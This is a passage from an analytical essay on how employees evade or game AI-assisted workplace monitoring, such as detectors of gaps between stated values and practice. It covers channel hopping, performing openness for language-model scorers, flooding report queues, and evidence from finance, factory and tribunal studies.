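Belot and Schröder conclude that students were retaliating for being distrusted, in the way that hurt them least. This fits the finding that lateness did not depend on the size of the penalty or on how long students said they had worked. But monitored students also had to come back another day for part of their pay, which might have annoyed them by itself. With about 30 students in each group, the true effect in the lenient group could plausibly be anywhere from 9 to 61 points.

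Turning up late didn't reduce the students' chance of a penalty, so it isn't gaming. It is still a warning about detectors with mild consequences. A lead who resents the detector may answer the support team more slowly, and the number of reports wouldn't reveal it.

### Meetings with an AI notetaker

The detector in the example depends on transcripts, and many companies now get these from AI notetakers, which record and summarise calls. The Economist's *You're not sending an e-mail. You're training a model* points out that these tools turn offhand remarks into permanent records that someone can search for patterns. At least some people probably speak more carefully as a result.

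Justin Daniels, a corporate lawyer in Atlanta, told AP in 2026: "I won't start talking about anything substantive until it's shut off". He worries that a notetaker's recording, if held by a third party, could cause a client to lose legal privilege. The same article suggests turning the notetaker off at the end of a meeting to discuss more delicate topics. If a team lead followed that advice, the transcript of a release meeting might leave out the discussion of defects.

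This evidence is one lawyer's habit and some etiquette tips, so it can't show how common the behaviour is, or whether people who leave the notetaker on say less. To test the second point, the software company could turn the notetaker off in a random half of its release meetings for a few months and count the defects attendees log in the following week. If they log more after unrecorded meetings, the transcripts are probably discouraging people from raising defects. Counting the defects mentioned in transcripts wouldn't work, because unrecorded meetings have no transcripts.

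### How to spot a shift

The first thing to check is how much people use the approved channels. Two of the banks in the FCA's review looked for staff who used approved apps much less than their peers. At the software company, this would mean comparing leads with those on similar teams at the same stage of a release. The company could also compare each lead's messages before and after staff heard about the detector, much as Yang compared countries before and after the reform, because a whole peer group may have cut back at the same time.

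Most people who write little have an ordinary reason. They may sit next to their team, work part-time, have been on leave, or find writing difficult. Faulty software may also be the reason. Banks told the FCA about outages and missing recordings, and one transcription service was largely inaccurate. The FCA says poor service can discourage staff from using recorded channels. The first check should therefore be whether the approved tool works, since fixing it may bring the conversation back without anyone investigating a lead.

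Employees sometimes leave a trace when they move a conversation to an unmonitored channel, by writing "call me" or "let's take this offline". Banks call this channel hopping, and some have added such phrases to the word lists they search for, along with emojis and GIFs. But people also propose a call because a subject is complicated, a colleague is upset, or the conversation involves someone's health or legal advice. The phrase is more suspicious if it follows a mention of a defect and no ticket appears within five days. Even then, this check only catches people who arrange their calls in company chat, which a team with a standing private group doesn't need to do.

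Decisions are harder to hide than conversations. When engineers fix a fault, the change is recorded in the code repository, which the detector in the example doesn't read. Suppose an engineer commits a large repair to the export function the morning after a release, and no ticket, message or transcript from the previous month mentions the fault. Somebody probably knew about it before the release. But a customer might have reported it overnight, the engineer might have found and fixed it in two hours, or the team might have discussed it properly in an office with no microphone. The reviewer can ask when the engineer first saw the fault and check the answer against the dates of earlier drafts of the code.

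Reviewers can also apply Mu and colleagues' method to transcripts, by checking whether people pause transcription more often in release week than in other weeks. People might pause it because release meetings involve customers' confidential data. If so, transcripts of meetings about the same customers at other times should have similar gaps.

None of these signs is reliable enough to justify discipline. Suppose 10 of the company's 200 leads have shifted their conversations, and unusually low use of chat flags 6 of them, along with 10% of the other 190. That makes 25 leads, 19 of them wrongly flagged. Suppose the company then checks those 25 for repairs with no earlier discussion, and finds them for 70% of the leads who have shifted and 10% of those who haven't. About six leads would remain, four of them correctly flagged. This assumes that the two signs are unrelated among honest leads, which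 is doubtful. A lead who sits beside the team will write few messages and also make decisions without a written discussion, so both checks would flag many of the same innocent people.

### What else people hide

Staff also move conversations for reasons unrelated to a company's values, such as to talk about a sick child, a difficult colleague, a job interview, pay or whether to form a union. In the United States, federal law protects most private-sector employees who discuss pay and working conditions with one another, even if they have no union. A company that treats every quiet channel as suspicious will eventually investigate people for exercising a legal right.

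Employees sometimes hide working methods that are better than the ones their managers asked for. *The Transparency Paradox* (Bernstein, 2012) describes a plant in southern China that was then the second-largest mobile phone factory in the world. The factory floor was open, and hat colours showed everyone's rank. Three students took jobs on the assembly lines without telling their co-workers that they were researchers. The operators soon taught them faster ways of working, and told them to go back to the official method whenever a manager came into view. One trick for attaching bar-code stickers was at least four times as fast as the approved procedure. The factory paid a flat rate per shift, so the operators earned nothing extra from these methods. They hid the methods because explaining an improvement wasn't worth the trouble, and they could be shouted at for breaking the rules.

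Bernstein then ran an experiment at the plant, which had 16 similar lines working two shifts each, or 32 line-shifts. Bernstein chose two lines at random, and the factory hung curtains around them for five months. Output on the four curtained line-shifts rose from an average of 216 to 240 defect-free units an hour, while output on the other 28 went from 219 to 218. The night shift thought the curtains were for something the day shift was doing, and its output also rose, so the improvement probably didn't come from workers feeling specially studied. Two lines is a small sample, but the difference was still statistically significant when Bernstein reduced the data to one figure per line before the change and one after.

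Operators said the curtains let them fix small problems at once, try new ideas, and stop wasting time on looking busy in the approved way. Bernstein calls the general pattern the transparency paradox, in which watching people more closely can lead them to conceal more, so managers learn less. *The Transparency Trap*, a later summary in Harvard Business Review (2014), adds that watched employees sometimes stop experimenting altogether.

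The software company should keep looking. The factory operators were hiding ways to make more phones, whereas a lead who hides a defect passes the harm on to customers. Privacy was also safe at the factory because managers could still see every line's output and quality on their computers. They needed that separate record because the operators were not candid with management even behind the curtain, and kept a whiteboard outside with smoothed hourly figures for visitors.

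The case for leaving some channels unmonitored therefore depends on having an independent measure of the result. The company could ban personal phones and put a notetaker in every meeting. As in the earlier worked table, making it harder to move to unmonitored channels might persuade some team leads to be honest. It would also expose private and lawful conversations, and engineers might stop raising tentative worries about what turn out to be real defects.

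I would close fewer channels than that. The company could record the meeting where a lead signs off a release and lists the known defects, leave the team's everyday chat unread, and check afterwards whether the support team knew about each fault before customers found it. It would lose some early warnings, including the engineer's message about the export function. But engineers would have less reason to move such messages to their own phones, and a lead who kept a defect off the list would risk being found out if a customer ran into it.

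## Staff who perform the stated values while practice stays the same

A team lead who has to keep conversations in company chat can still game the detector by writing messages that sound open. Suppose the software company adds an openness score, with a language model rating each lead's messages from 0 to 100. Writing "Flagging this early so nobody gets a surprise" or thanking an engineer for speaking up will raise the score. Either takes about ten seconds and doesn't affect the release, whereas logging a serious defect may delay it.

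The lead can write frankly about a misaligned button, never mention the export function, and score well without lying. The detector could catch this only if it had evidence about the export function from another source.

Writing assistants make performing even easier. In the earlier table, performing took 3 units of effort and came to 11 in total, compared with 10 for honest change. If an assistant rewrites each message to sound open, the effort might fall to 1 and the total to 9. That would make performing the best option for a lead who would find it awkward to move conversations elsewhere. Scores can also rise without any gaming. If the company gives everyone an assistant that softens blunt messages, every team may start to sound more open in the same week.

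### Companies that write for machine readers

The best large-scale evidence that people reword text for an algorithm comes from company filings. *How to Talk When a Machine is Listening?* (Cao, Jiang and colleagues, 2020) examines 324,607 annual and quarterly reports filed with the SEC from 2004 to 2016.

The researchers first estimated which companies could expect machine readers. The SEC's logs record who downloads each filing, and the researchers counted an internet address as a machine if it was a known web crawler or downloaded the filings of more than 50 companies in a day. For each new filing, they averaged the machine downloads of the company's filings over the previous four quarters. Software probably analysed the downloaded text, since five of the ten heaviest downloaders were quantitative hedge funds, such as Renaissance Technologies and Two Sigma, though a download alone doesn't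 prove it.

They also needed a date when the scoring rule became known. In 2011 the finance researchers Loughran and McDonald published a list of words that are negative in financial writing. An older, general-purpose list of negative words from Harvard includes words such as "liability" that are usually neutral in finance. If companies were writing for machines, they should have started avoiding words on the new list after 2011, but not words on the old one.

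An average filing contained about 16 words per thousand from the new list. After 2011, a company with machine downloads one standard deviation higher used about one fewer per thousand, beyond any earlier difference. Use of words on the Harvard list did not fall in the same way and may have risen slightly, perhaps because writers swapped in synonyms. Companies with many machine readers and companies with few had moved in parallel until 2011. The words that companies dropped most included "restatement", "misstatement" and "declined".

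One word in sixteen is a modest change, and companies might have had less bad news to report. Cao and colleagues therefore controlled for restatements, restructurings and forced departures of chief executives, and the result held. They also mention in a footnote that the new list predicted share returns less well after 2011. This fits Goodhart's law, but they point out that published predictors often weaken anyway.

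A value-gap detector would use a language model instead of a word list, but this may not do much to prevent gaming. In 2018 Google released BERT, a model that takes whole sentences into account. Companies with more AI-equipped investors then made larger cuts than other companies in the share of sentences that a version of BERT rated negative. This test is weaker than the main test because it covers only 2016 to 2019.

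The effect could be smaller in a team's chat than in company filings. Lawyers and investor-relations staff can spend weeks on one filing, and they had a published list of words to avoid and a share price at stake. A lead writes dozens of messages a day and has to guess the criteria. But the effect could also be larger. Companies in industries with a high risk of lawsuits reworded less, presumably because misleading investors can be expensive, and a lead who sounds more open than they are runs hardly any such risk. The study is good evidence that people adapt their wording to a machine reader when it benefits them, but it can't be used to predict how much an openness score would rise.

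### Advertised values and symbolic compliance

Companies also advertise values on their websites, where making a claim takes almost no effort. *The Value of Corporate Culture* (Guiso, Sapienza and Zingales, 2013) found that 85% of S&P 500 companies did so in 2011, and that 70% listed integrity. Companies that advertised integrity were no more profitable than others and faced class actions about as often. Their customers were more satisfied, possibly because the values were addressed to customers.

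*The Value of Corporate Values* (2011), an earlier draft by Guiso, Sapienza and Zingales, compared the values advertised on company websites with employee surveys and found no correlation, much as Sull and colleagues later did with Glassdoor reviews. Managers' answers were no closer to the advertised values than other employees' answers, so the gap can't be explained only by managers holding those values and failing to pass them on.

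Employees' views of top managers' integrity did track company performance. The survey asked employees to rate two statements, "Management's actions match its words" and "Management is honest and ethical in its business practices". Companies one standard deviation higher on perceived integrity were, on average, 0.19 standard deviations higher on Tobin's q, which compares a company's market value with the book value of its assets. This is only a correlation, and all the companies had applied to be ranked as good employers. Contented employees also tend to rate everything highly, and Guiso and colleagues tried to correct for this with a question about physical safety.

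The software company could borrow the first statement and ask engineers anonymously whether their lead's actions match the lead's words. Writing nicer messages would do little to change the answers, because the engineers know which defects the lead told them not to report.

The American sociologist Lauren Edelman studied a similar problem in civil rights law. The law banned discrimination at work but did not make clear what employers had to do to comply. Many responded by creating equal-opportunity offices, written policies and complaint procedures. Edelman argued that these showed attention to the law whether or not they changed how employers treated anyone, a pattern known as symbolic compliance. Over time, judges came to accept such structures as evidence of fair treatment, often without checking whether they worked, so employers had in effect helped to write the standard that courts applied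 to them.

A company can repeat this mistake when it updates its detector. Suppose reviewers pick out messages as good examples of openness, and engineers train the next version on them. If leads have already learned to write such messages, the new version will define openness by that performance.

### Activity trackers and AI leaderboards

Staff already perform for simpler systems. A 2026 Wall Street Journal column, reprinted by Hindustan Times, advises employees on how to look good to AI productivity trackers. It recommends putting every phone call in the calendar, because some trackers check it before treating an "away" status as idleness. It also suggests aiming for about 80% activity, since 90% could look suspicious. For employees determined to cheat, it recommends a device that physically moves the mouse instead of software that simulates the movement, because security systems increasingly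 block the software. The columnist talked to people who make these trackers and people who game them, so the advice is informed, but the column isn't evidence of how many employees follow it.

An activity tracker mostly measures whether someone is using a computer. A small motor that moves the mouse can fake that, but a company that finds the motor has clear proof of cheating. A value-gap detector judges meaning, so fooling it takes plausible text, which used to require some thought. However, no single message proves that a lead was only performing the stated values. The fake text can also mislead colleagues, whereas a moving mouse misleads only the tracker. For example, a lead's message that everything is in hand may persuade a support engineer not to ask questions.

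The closest case of staff performing a value is employees inflating their AI use, since many employers treat enthusiasm for AI almost as a stated value. Amazon employees ran the company's AI tool on trivial tasks to climb a leaderboard that ranked them by usage, according to Roytburg (2026) in *‘That doesn’t sound very healthy’*, which drew on Financial Times reporting. The leaderboard measured usage in tokens, the small pieces of text that a model reads and writes. Amazon had told staff that the count would not affect performance reviews, but several worried that managers were watching it anyway. One employee admitted to cheating after management complained that they weren't using AI enough, according to 404 Media's *Amazon shuts down internal AI leaderboard after employees cheated*.

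So a company can't prevent gaming just by promising that a score has no consequences. Amazon also had an advantage over the software company, because inflated usage costs money. According to heise online's *Too much tokenmaxxing?*, a senior vice president told staff that the leaderboard had led to extra costs. WTOP News reported in *A flex in corporate America, AI ‘tokenmaxxing’ fades* (2026) that by July 2026 heavy token use was going out of fashion across American companies as the bills came in. Insincere messages don't add to the software company's bills, so staff could go on performing openness for years.

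Surveys suggest that the behaviour is common, though the figures come from firms that sell workplace services or software. ITPro's *Faking it* reports that 48% of 1,000 American workers surveyed by Visier, a workforce analytics firm, admitted exaggerating their AI use or expertise. In a survey by JobAssist, 39% had drawn managers' attention to their AI use while believing it hadn't helped, according to TechRadar's *Workers feel pressure to use AI and show off to bosses*. In a third survey, the share of American workers who admitted having faked knowledge of AI in a meeting fell from 45.2% in 2025 to 28.3% a year later, according to Fortune's *Workers are lying less about AI* (2026). Perhaps more workers now know how to use AI, including some who used to pretend. They may also have become less willing to admit pretending.

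A replacement measure may have the same problem. Salesforce has proposed counting what people do with AI instead of how many tokens they use. Axios' *Salesforce takes on "tokenmaxxing"* (2026) warns that this could become another vanity metric, because Salesforce wrote the formula and decides what counts as a unit of work.

### Scoring causes instead of signs

Meta's chief technology officer said that his best engineer was spending the equivalent of his salary on tokens and was five to ten times more productive as a result. A company might gain by encouraging heavy AI use if that use made the engineer productive, but if good engineers just find more uses for AI, rewarding use increases token consumption without producing more good engineers.

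Miller, Milli and Hardt (2019) build a theory on the distinction between improving and only looking better in *Strategic Classification is Causal Modeling in Disguise*. Their example is an employer that scores job applicants on contributions to open-source software. If contributing makes people better engineers, applicants who respond to the rule will improve. If skill leads to contributions but contributing doesn't build skill, they will only look better. The researchers define the improvement from a scoring rule as the average true outcome after people react to it minus the average before, and they call the result gaming if the difference is zero or less. They prove that designing a rule that produces improvement is, in general, as hard as finding out what causes the outcome.

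Scoring a mere sign can still work. In one of their examples, a cause X raises an outcome Y, Y raises a sign Z, and the employer scores only Z. People can change X, Z or both, and the improvement comes out as

improvement = −C₁₂

where C₁₂, as in Holmstrom and Milgrom's formula, is how much effort on one raises the cost of further effort on the other. At C₁₂ = −0.5 the outcome rises by 0.5. At zero it stays put, and at +0.5 it falls by 0.5, because people neglect the cause to work on the sign.

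For the software company, X is how thoroughly a lead collects known defects from the team, and Z is how open the lead's messages sound. A lead who has collected the defects probably finds it easier to write convincingly about them, so C₁₂ may once have been negative. With a writing assistant, a lead who has collected nothing can send an equally convincing message, which pushes C₁₂ towards zero. So an openness score that helped in 2020 might not help now.

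*The Role of Causal Features in Strategic Classification for Robustness and Alignment* (Góis, Hegde and colleagues, 2026) compares scores based only on the causes of an outcome with scores that also use features correlated with it. For example, a bank might predict whether applicants will repay a loan. Income affects repayment directly, while education may be correlated with repayment only because both depend on social background. The researchers prove that a rule based on causes alone can classify everyone correctly after people have reacted to it, however hard they try to pass. This requires that unobserved factors matter only within a limited range of cases, and that everyone can make enough real effort to leave that range.

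Unobserved factors usually matter everywhere, which makes the advantage smaller. A rule based on causes and trained on old data still has a limit on how badly it can do after people react, while a rule that also uses signs has none, though it can be more accurate when people aren't reacting. In simulations, the best rule put less weight on the sign the more people were willing to spend on passing. The tests used synthetic and partly synthetic data, and none involved employees.

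In the model, though, anyone who raises a causal feature really changes it. Real companies measure causes through records, which leads can fake. Asking every engineer for known defects before a release probably does cause more logging, but a lead can tick a "team consulted" box without asking anyone. The company therefore needs to measure the outcome as well.

The software company could start with that outcome by checking whether each defect found by a customer, tester or engineer within three months of a release had been logged before the release. A lead can't easily fake this, because customers will find defects whatever the lead writes in chat. To rule out vague tickets, the company would count a ticket only if a support engineer can recognise the fault from it.

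Leads can probably get engineers to log more defects by asking each one for known defects before signing off a release, letting engineers open tickets without permission, or setting aside an hour for writing defects up. The company can't be sure which of these works, so it could require the hour in a random half of its teams and see whether those teams log more. It should then score leads on the steps that increase logging, and leave tone out of appraisals.

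### Comparing the language score with the outcome

The openness score is still worth calculating, because a gap between it and the outcome score is a sign that staff are performing openness. Suppose the average openness score rises from 60 to 85 in the six months after launch. The company randomly samples 400 defects from releases before the launch and 400 from releases after it. In each sample, staff had logged 240 of the defects before the release, so the outcome score stays at 60%.

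Suppose that before launch, teams that scored 10 points higher on openness logged 4 percentage points more of their defects. If that relation still held, a 25-point rise in the openness score would go with a 10-point rise in logging, to 70%. The margin of error on the change in logging is about 7 points either way, so chance is unlikely to have hidden a rise that large. For a single lead with ten defects in each period, the margin would exceed 40 points. The company can therefore use the comparison to learn that its openness score has stopped working, but not to identify which leads are only performing openness.

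Two innocent explanations are easy to check. The vendor may have updated the language model, which the company can check by rescoring old messages with the current version. Or the company may have introduced a writing assistant, in which case scores should jump on the date people got it.

Practice could also have changed even though the share of defects logged stayed at 60%. Staff can't log defects they don't know about, so the company should check how many of the 160 unlogged defects in each sample staff knew about. Suppose code drafts and old messages show that they knew about 100 of them both times. Then they logged 240 of 340 known defects, or 71%, before and after launch, and practice hasn't changed. But if the number known and unlogged fell from 100 to 40, the share of known defects that staff logged rose from 71% to 86%. Leads would have become more open while testing got worse. This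 second measure is fairer to leads but easier to game, since a lead can avoid leaving any trace of having known about a defect. The company should therefore keep both measures.

### Whether performance can become practice

A lead who writes openly for long enough may become open. Srivastava and colleagues suggest something similar, that people who keep up a facade come to accept the culture or quit. A 1959 experiment by Festinger and Carlsmith gives the idea some support. They paid students either $1 or $20 to tell someone that a dull task had been interesting. The students who got $1 later rated the task as more enjoyable than those who got $20, supposedly because $20 was reason enough to lie and $1 wasn't. The experiment was small, and later work in this tradition has had mixed results.

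Even taken at face value, it suggests that performance turns into belief when people have little outside reason to perform. A lead who writes open messages to avoid discipline has a strong outside reason, and one whose assistant writes the messages is barely performing. The objection is therefore more convincing for a private coaching tool than for a detector that reports to compliance.

Pressure from co-workers may be a better way to turn stated values into practice. Guiso and colleagues argue that declaring a value helps to make it a norm, which people can enforce by shunning someone who breaks it. When a defect goes unlogged, an engineer could quote the lead's own words about openness. That seems plausible on a team where engineers dare to do it. But the researchers found no link in their own data between the values companies declare and those employees perceive, so declaring a value is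 not enough by itself. Miller and colleagues' example shows that rewarding a sign can bring real change, but only where changing conduct makes the sign easier to produce.

No field study appears to have shown staff first performing a value for a monitoring system and later practising it, so the company would have to check for itself whether this is happening. If leads are starting to practise the value, logging should rise some time after the language score does, and first among the leads who changed their wording earliest. Leads should also become more open about things the detector doesn't score, such as slipping delivery dates, and engineers should rate their leads' actions as closer to their words. If leads are only performing, their openness will stay limited to scored subjects and should fade when the company stops scoring them.

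The company should decide in advance how long to wait, because anyone can defend a flat outcome by saying the change needs more time. Two releases seems reasonable for a habit as simple as opening a ticket. If the outcome is still at 60% after that, the company should stop rewarding the language and work on what makes leads reluctant to log defects.

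## Flooding the people who review reports

A team lead who can't keep a defect away from the detector can still try to stop reviewers from noticing the report about it. The lead could ask the team to mention every spelling mistake and misaligned button in chat and leave them unlogged past the five-day limit. The detector would correctly apply its rule and report each one, so the report about the export function would be one of fifty. Nobody seems to have studied staff who flood reviewers on purpose. The closest evidence comes from banks that report too many transactions to the authorities and from workplace complaints that employees write with AI. These reports and complaints can overload the people who read them, mostly without anyone intending it.

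Queues also fill up for other reasons. Staff who fear blame for staying silent may report everything they see. Some people file complaints against rivals. For example, a lead who expects an engineer to speak up might accuse the engineer of something first, so that the engineer's report looks like revenge. The detector also raises false alarms. Only flooding and complaints against rivals are gaming, but reviewers see all of these reports in the same queue. Anxious staff will soon report less if the company mistakes them for saboteurs.

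### What extra reports do to the queue

Suppose the company extends the detector from defects to all its stated values, and reviewers get 200 reports a week. Of these, 20 are real, meaning they describe a gap somebody should act on. The reviewers have time to read 100. If they choose at random, they find 10 of the real ones. Then 300 false reports arrive as well. The reviewers can now read only a fifth of the reports instead of half, so they find 4 real ones. To find 10 again by reading more, they would have to read 250 reports a week, so the company would need two and a half times as many reviewers.

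Sorting the queue first would cost much less. Suppose a language model picks out 80% of the real reports and 20% of the false ones as worth reading. It would pass on 16 real and 96 false reports, and reviewers who read 100 of those 112 would find about 14 real ones, more than before the flood. Even a poor model would restore the original 10 if it got half of the real reports into the 100 that reviewers read. But this assumes that the extra reports look false. If their writers imitate real reports well enough that the model picks out 60% of the extra ones, reviewers would find only about 7 real reports.

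The earlier worked table assumed that flooding halves the chance that a reviewer acts. In this queue, that would take 200 extra reports a week, which is a lot for one lead to arrange by hand. Every other lead with something to hide would benefit too, so each has a reason to let someone else do the work. Deliberate flooding was therefore probably rare when people had to write every complaint themselves, but a language model can write 200 plausible ones in minutes.

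A flood of reports from one team should be fairly easy to spot, because in release week a few people would suddenly stop logging the trivial defects they used to log. A new tester who notices more defects could cause the same burst of reports, so a reviewer should ask about that before accusing anyone.

### False alarms from the detector

The original 200 reports could pile up without any gaming. Suppose the detector checks 3,625 exchanges a week and 25 of them show a real gap. With the same error rates as in the first example, it catches 80% of the 25 and wrongly flags 5% of the other 3,600, which gives 20 real reports and 180 false ones. Nine in ten reports are false, compared with about a quarter in the first example, where real gaps were much more common because leads held back 60 of 400 defects.

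A stricter threshold can help even though the detector misses more real gaps. Suppose it catches 60% of them but wrongly flags just 1% of the other exchanges. It sends 15 real reports and 36 false ones. Reviewers can read all 51 and find 15 real gaps instead of 10. If they had time to read all 200 reports from the original threshold, the stricter one would be a mistake, because they would find 15 gaps instead of 20. The stricter threshold could also drop cases in which a nervous engineer only hints that something is wrong, since a hint is weaker evidence.

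Whoever sets the detector's threshold may resist making it stricter. If the detector misses a serious defect that reaches customers, people will want to know why, but nobody gets into trouble over one more false alarm.

### Why heavier penalties for silence can backfire

*A Theory of “Crying Wolf”* (Takáts, 2006) studies this kind of lopsided blame in banking. American banks must report suspicious transactions to the government, which uses the reports to decide what to investigate. The government can fine a bank for failing to report a transaction that later turns out to be money laundering, but not for reporting a legal one.

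In the model, a bank can pay to examine a transaction, and it then sees either a worrying or a reassuring signal. The signal is sometimes wrong, and the report is too short to convey how suspicious the bank is. The bank will report even a reassuring transaction when

β₀ · I₀ · F > c

where β₀ is the chance that the transaction is laundering despite the reassuring signal, I₀ is the chance that the government uncovers laundering nobody reported, F is the fine and c is the cost of filing a report. Once the fine is high enough, the bank reports everything, and the government learns no more than if the bank had reported nothing. If the fine is too low, the bank doesn't bother to examine transactions at all. So as fines rise, successful prosecutions first increase and then fall back to where they started. Takáts calls this an information Laffer curve, after the curve in tax theory on which a very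 high rate brings in less revenue.

Suppose the software company penalises engineers who fail to report a held-back defect. Leads are holding back one defect in ten. An engineer who looks into a defect gets the right impression 80% of the time, so a reassuring impression still leaves a 2.7% chance that the lead is hiding it. Looking into a defect and filing a report each take 1 unit of effort, the penalty is measured in the same units, and the company eventually discovers half of the unreported cases. As in Takáts's model, nobody can file without having looked. At a penalty below 31.5, the engineer does better by not looking. Between 31.5 and 74, the engineer looks and reports only the worrying cases, which is what the company wants. Above 74, the engineer looks and reports every case.

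If an AI tool cuts the cost of filing to 0.1, the useful range disappears, because the engineer doesn't look when the penalty is below 22 and reports every defect when it is above 22. Takáts anticipated that technology would lower the cost of reporting in this way, and proposed charging banks a fee for each report. Takáts also suggested lowering fines and setting a period in which banks with a good reporting record can't be fined. Finally, Takáts argued that fines should fall as laundering becomes more harmful, because the government will then investigate more and catch more unreported cases.

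The American figures fit the theory. Total fines and restitution for money laundering rose sixfold between 1996 and 2001. The number of reports banks filed grew by about 20,000 a year between 1997 and 2000, and by about 45,000 a year between 2001 and 2004. Prosecutions peaked in 1999 and then declined, although estimates of the amount laundered were stable. The Treasury bureau that collects the reports complained that banks were filing them whether or not the conduct was suspicious.

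However, this is one country's trend with no comparison group. Takáts counted only cases in which laundering was the most serious offence, so prosecutors could have used the reports in cases they charged as something else. They may also have had other priorities after September 2001. Gara, Manaresi and colleagues (2019), in *The impact of anti money laundering oversight on banks’ suspicious transaction reporting*, used better data from Italy to compare banks' reports before and after inspections by the authorities. Inspections led banks to file more reports, and the increase wasn't limited to low-quality ones. This shows that more reports needn't mean worse ones. It is consistent with Takáts's model, which also predicts that moderate pressure helps.

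The company also has an advantage over Takáts's government, because its reviewers can call the engineer. A report form could ask how sure the engineer is and why. The engineer could then report a mild worry without burying the serious ones, as long as nobody punishes the engineer for having been only 30% sure.

### Complaints that employees write with AI

Employers and tribunals are already dealing with the effects of complaints that take almost no effort to write. In Britain and Ireland, a grievance is a formal complaint by an employee to their employer. Unlike a detector's report, it comes from a person who chose to complain, usually about their own treatment, but both can give reviewers too much to read.

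In Ireland, the Workplace Relations Commission, which hears employment disputes, received 10,559 complaint applications in 2025, up 44% from 7,316 in 2024. According to The Irish Times, the commission attributed the rise to new and more complex areas of dispute and to greater awareness of legal rights. Moira Grassick of Peninsula Ireland, a firm that advises employers, argues that tools such as ChatGPT have also made it easier for people without lawyers to complain. The commission's new online complaint form may also have contributed. It was launched in September 2024 to replace one that many people had found difficult, according to the Department of Enterprise's *Workplace Relations Commission publishes 2024 Annual Report*.

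The number of allegations rose by 28%, more slowly than the number of applications, the Workplace Relations Commission (2026) reported. It reached 19,068, according to Mason Hayes & Curran's *WRC 2025 Annual Report round up* (2026), so the average application went from about 2.0 allegations to 1.8. AI therefore probably wasn't mainly adding extra allegations to each application, though it could still have encouraged more people to apply. The median wait rose from 133 days in January 2025 to 174 in December, but the commission also held 14% fewer hearings that year, so extra complaints don't fully explain the longer wait.

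British figures show a similar rise. Employment tribunals received 50,000 claims from individual workers in the year to March 2026, 39% more than the year before, and closed 12% fewer such cases, according to *Tribunal Statistics Quarterly* (2026). A later edition reported that claims in April to June 2026 were 28% higher than in the same months of 2025, with a record 70,000 cases open. The statisticians' commentary doesn't mention AI, but the October 2025 minutes of the tribunals' user group mention it alongside an increase in whistleblowing and discrimination claims, according to Ganguly in *Employment Tribunal claims are rising rapidly*.

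The clearest sign of AI's influence is in applications for interim relief, an emergency order that can keep a dismissed employee on full pay until the main hearing. In Employment Tribunals' *Applications for interim relief* (2026), the tribunals' two presidents write that they used to receive perhaps 20 applications a year across Great Britain. Most offices now get about that many each month, often with indications of AI use. Most applications fail, but tribunals must by law decide them as soon as practicable, so they often postpone other people's hearings to make room. An article on Mondaq, which carries law firms' articles, points out that employers can't recover the pay if the employee later loses, so even a weak application may seem worth making. The software company should expect the same problem if it lets staff mark complaints as urgent and handles those first.

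Most of these complainants are not trying to game anyone. Irwin Mitchell's *Lawyers Say AI-driven Complaints Raise Unrealistic Hopes, Deepening Workplace Divides* (2025) reports that 60% of 200 British HR professionals polled suspected AI in at least one grievance, but using AI to write a complaint is not evidence of whether it is true. An employment lawyer writing in The National Law Review advises employers to assume that the employee used AI for lack of vocabulary or confidence. The lawyer has the impression that a number of employees are as surprised as their employers by what their grievances contain, and that a few want to put a colleague through an ordeal or leave with a payoff. But this lawyer advises employers, and nobody seems to have counted how many complaints fall into either group.

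Reports written with harmless motives still add to the queue. AI tools can turn ten overlapping concerns into what look like ten separate allegations, as the Mondaq article notes, and each takes time to read. If longer reports cut the number that the software company's reviewers could read from 100 to 50, the reviewers would find only 2 of the 20 real reports in a queue of 500.

### Remedies and the complaints they could silence

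Employers are waiting for official advice. Acas (2026), the British public body that helps to resolve workplace disputes, consulted from July to September on a new code for grievances. The draft encourages both sides to try informal steps first, and suggests that a short, clear explanation will often be enough to start a formal grievance. It leaves open whether the code should deal with AI, and Acas asked for views on this. Acas had not published the final version by the end of November, according to *Managing AI Generated Grievances* (2026), a guide by the law firm Lewis Silkin. Another law firm, Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer, reports that the code should take effect in 2027.

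The obvious response to a long, vague complaint is to talk to the person who sent it. Lewis Silkin recommends an early meeting to agree on a list of issues, and The National Law Review's contributor suggests asking what would have to change for the employee to consider the matter settled. A meeting would quickly expose a rival who can't name a single incident. But an engineer who used AI because they find it hard to describe a row with their lead may find it just as hard in person. The contributor thinks investigators can drop an allegation if the employee gives no specifics, which saves time but is hard on people who don't remember dates well. Employees who complain about their own manager should be free to skip an informal chat with that manager. But under the draft code, a tribunal could change compensation by up to 25% if either side unreasonably fails to attempt informal resolution,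 according to Keystone Law's *The Proposed Revised Acas Code* (2026), so some employees may feel they have to go.

Lewis Silkin advises triaging complaints early by looking for signs of discrimination or whistleblowing, which inflated legal language can obscure. But if a sorter ranks complaints by their wording, it will favour an employee whose AI tool wrote "protected disclosure" over one who wrote that the export thing is still broken and they've been told to leave it. It would be better to rank complaints by details a reviewer can check, such as a named defect, a date or a late repair in the code repository. Even then, engineers with the least access to records will tend to rank lowest.

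Reviewers can estimate how often this happens by reading a random sample of the rejected reports. The sorter in the earlier example rejects 388 of the 500 reports, including 4 real ones. If reviewers use 10 of their 100 weekly readings for randomly chosen rejects, they will find a missed real report about once every ten weeks. But they will find only about 13 real reports a week, instead of 14, among those the sorter selected, so they will find fewer real reports overall. The sample is still worthwhile because after a year it gives the company a rough estimate of what the sorter misses and some idea of whose complaints those are. Without a sorter, choosing reports at random at least stops people from getting theirs read first because of how they wrote them, but whether a genuine complaint gets read then depends on luck.

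Length limits help reviewers read faster. The tribunals' presidents allow a judge one hour to read the papers for an interim relief hearing, and expect tribunals to limit pages or words. An AI tool can shorten a complaint as easily as it can lengthen one, so a limit won't reduce the number of complaints. A limit might also exclude an engineer whose case rests on thirty small incidents, none serious alone. Acas's draft handles this sensibly by letting people start with a short account and add more later. Lewis Silkin warns that a grievance over the word limit is still a grievance, so employers should treat the limit as guidance.

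Another article on Mondaq suggests grouping allegations by theme and, where possible, agreeing on the scope with the employee. Grouping also helps with copied complaints. If 240 of the 300 extra reports are variations on 10 originals, merging them cuts the queue from 500 to 270, and reviewers choosing at random find about 7 real ones instead of 4. But if ten engineers independently complain about the same lead, their reports will also look like duplicates. Merging those reports into one item would hide the best reason to believe them, which is that ten people complained separately. The system should therefore show how many different people complained and let reviewers open each original, because one of the ten may describe something worse than the rest.

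Penalties for knowingly false complaints are aimed at people who use complaints as weapons, but reviewers can rarely prove what someone knew. Suppose getting a defect fixed is worth 4 to an honest engineer, who thinks there is a 10% chance that reviewers will wrongly call the complaint malicious. If the penalty is 50, the expected loss is 5, so the engineer keeps quiet. A careful liar may face about the same chance of being penalized. The company should keep such penalties for cases with hard evidence, such as a forged message, and never infer a lie from a bad motive, since a rival who reports a lead out of spite may still be right. Penalties also create more work. The tribunals' presidents note that applications for interim relief now lead to further applications and counter-applications over costs.

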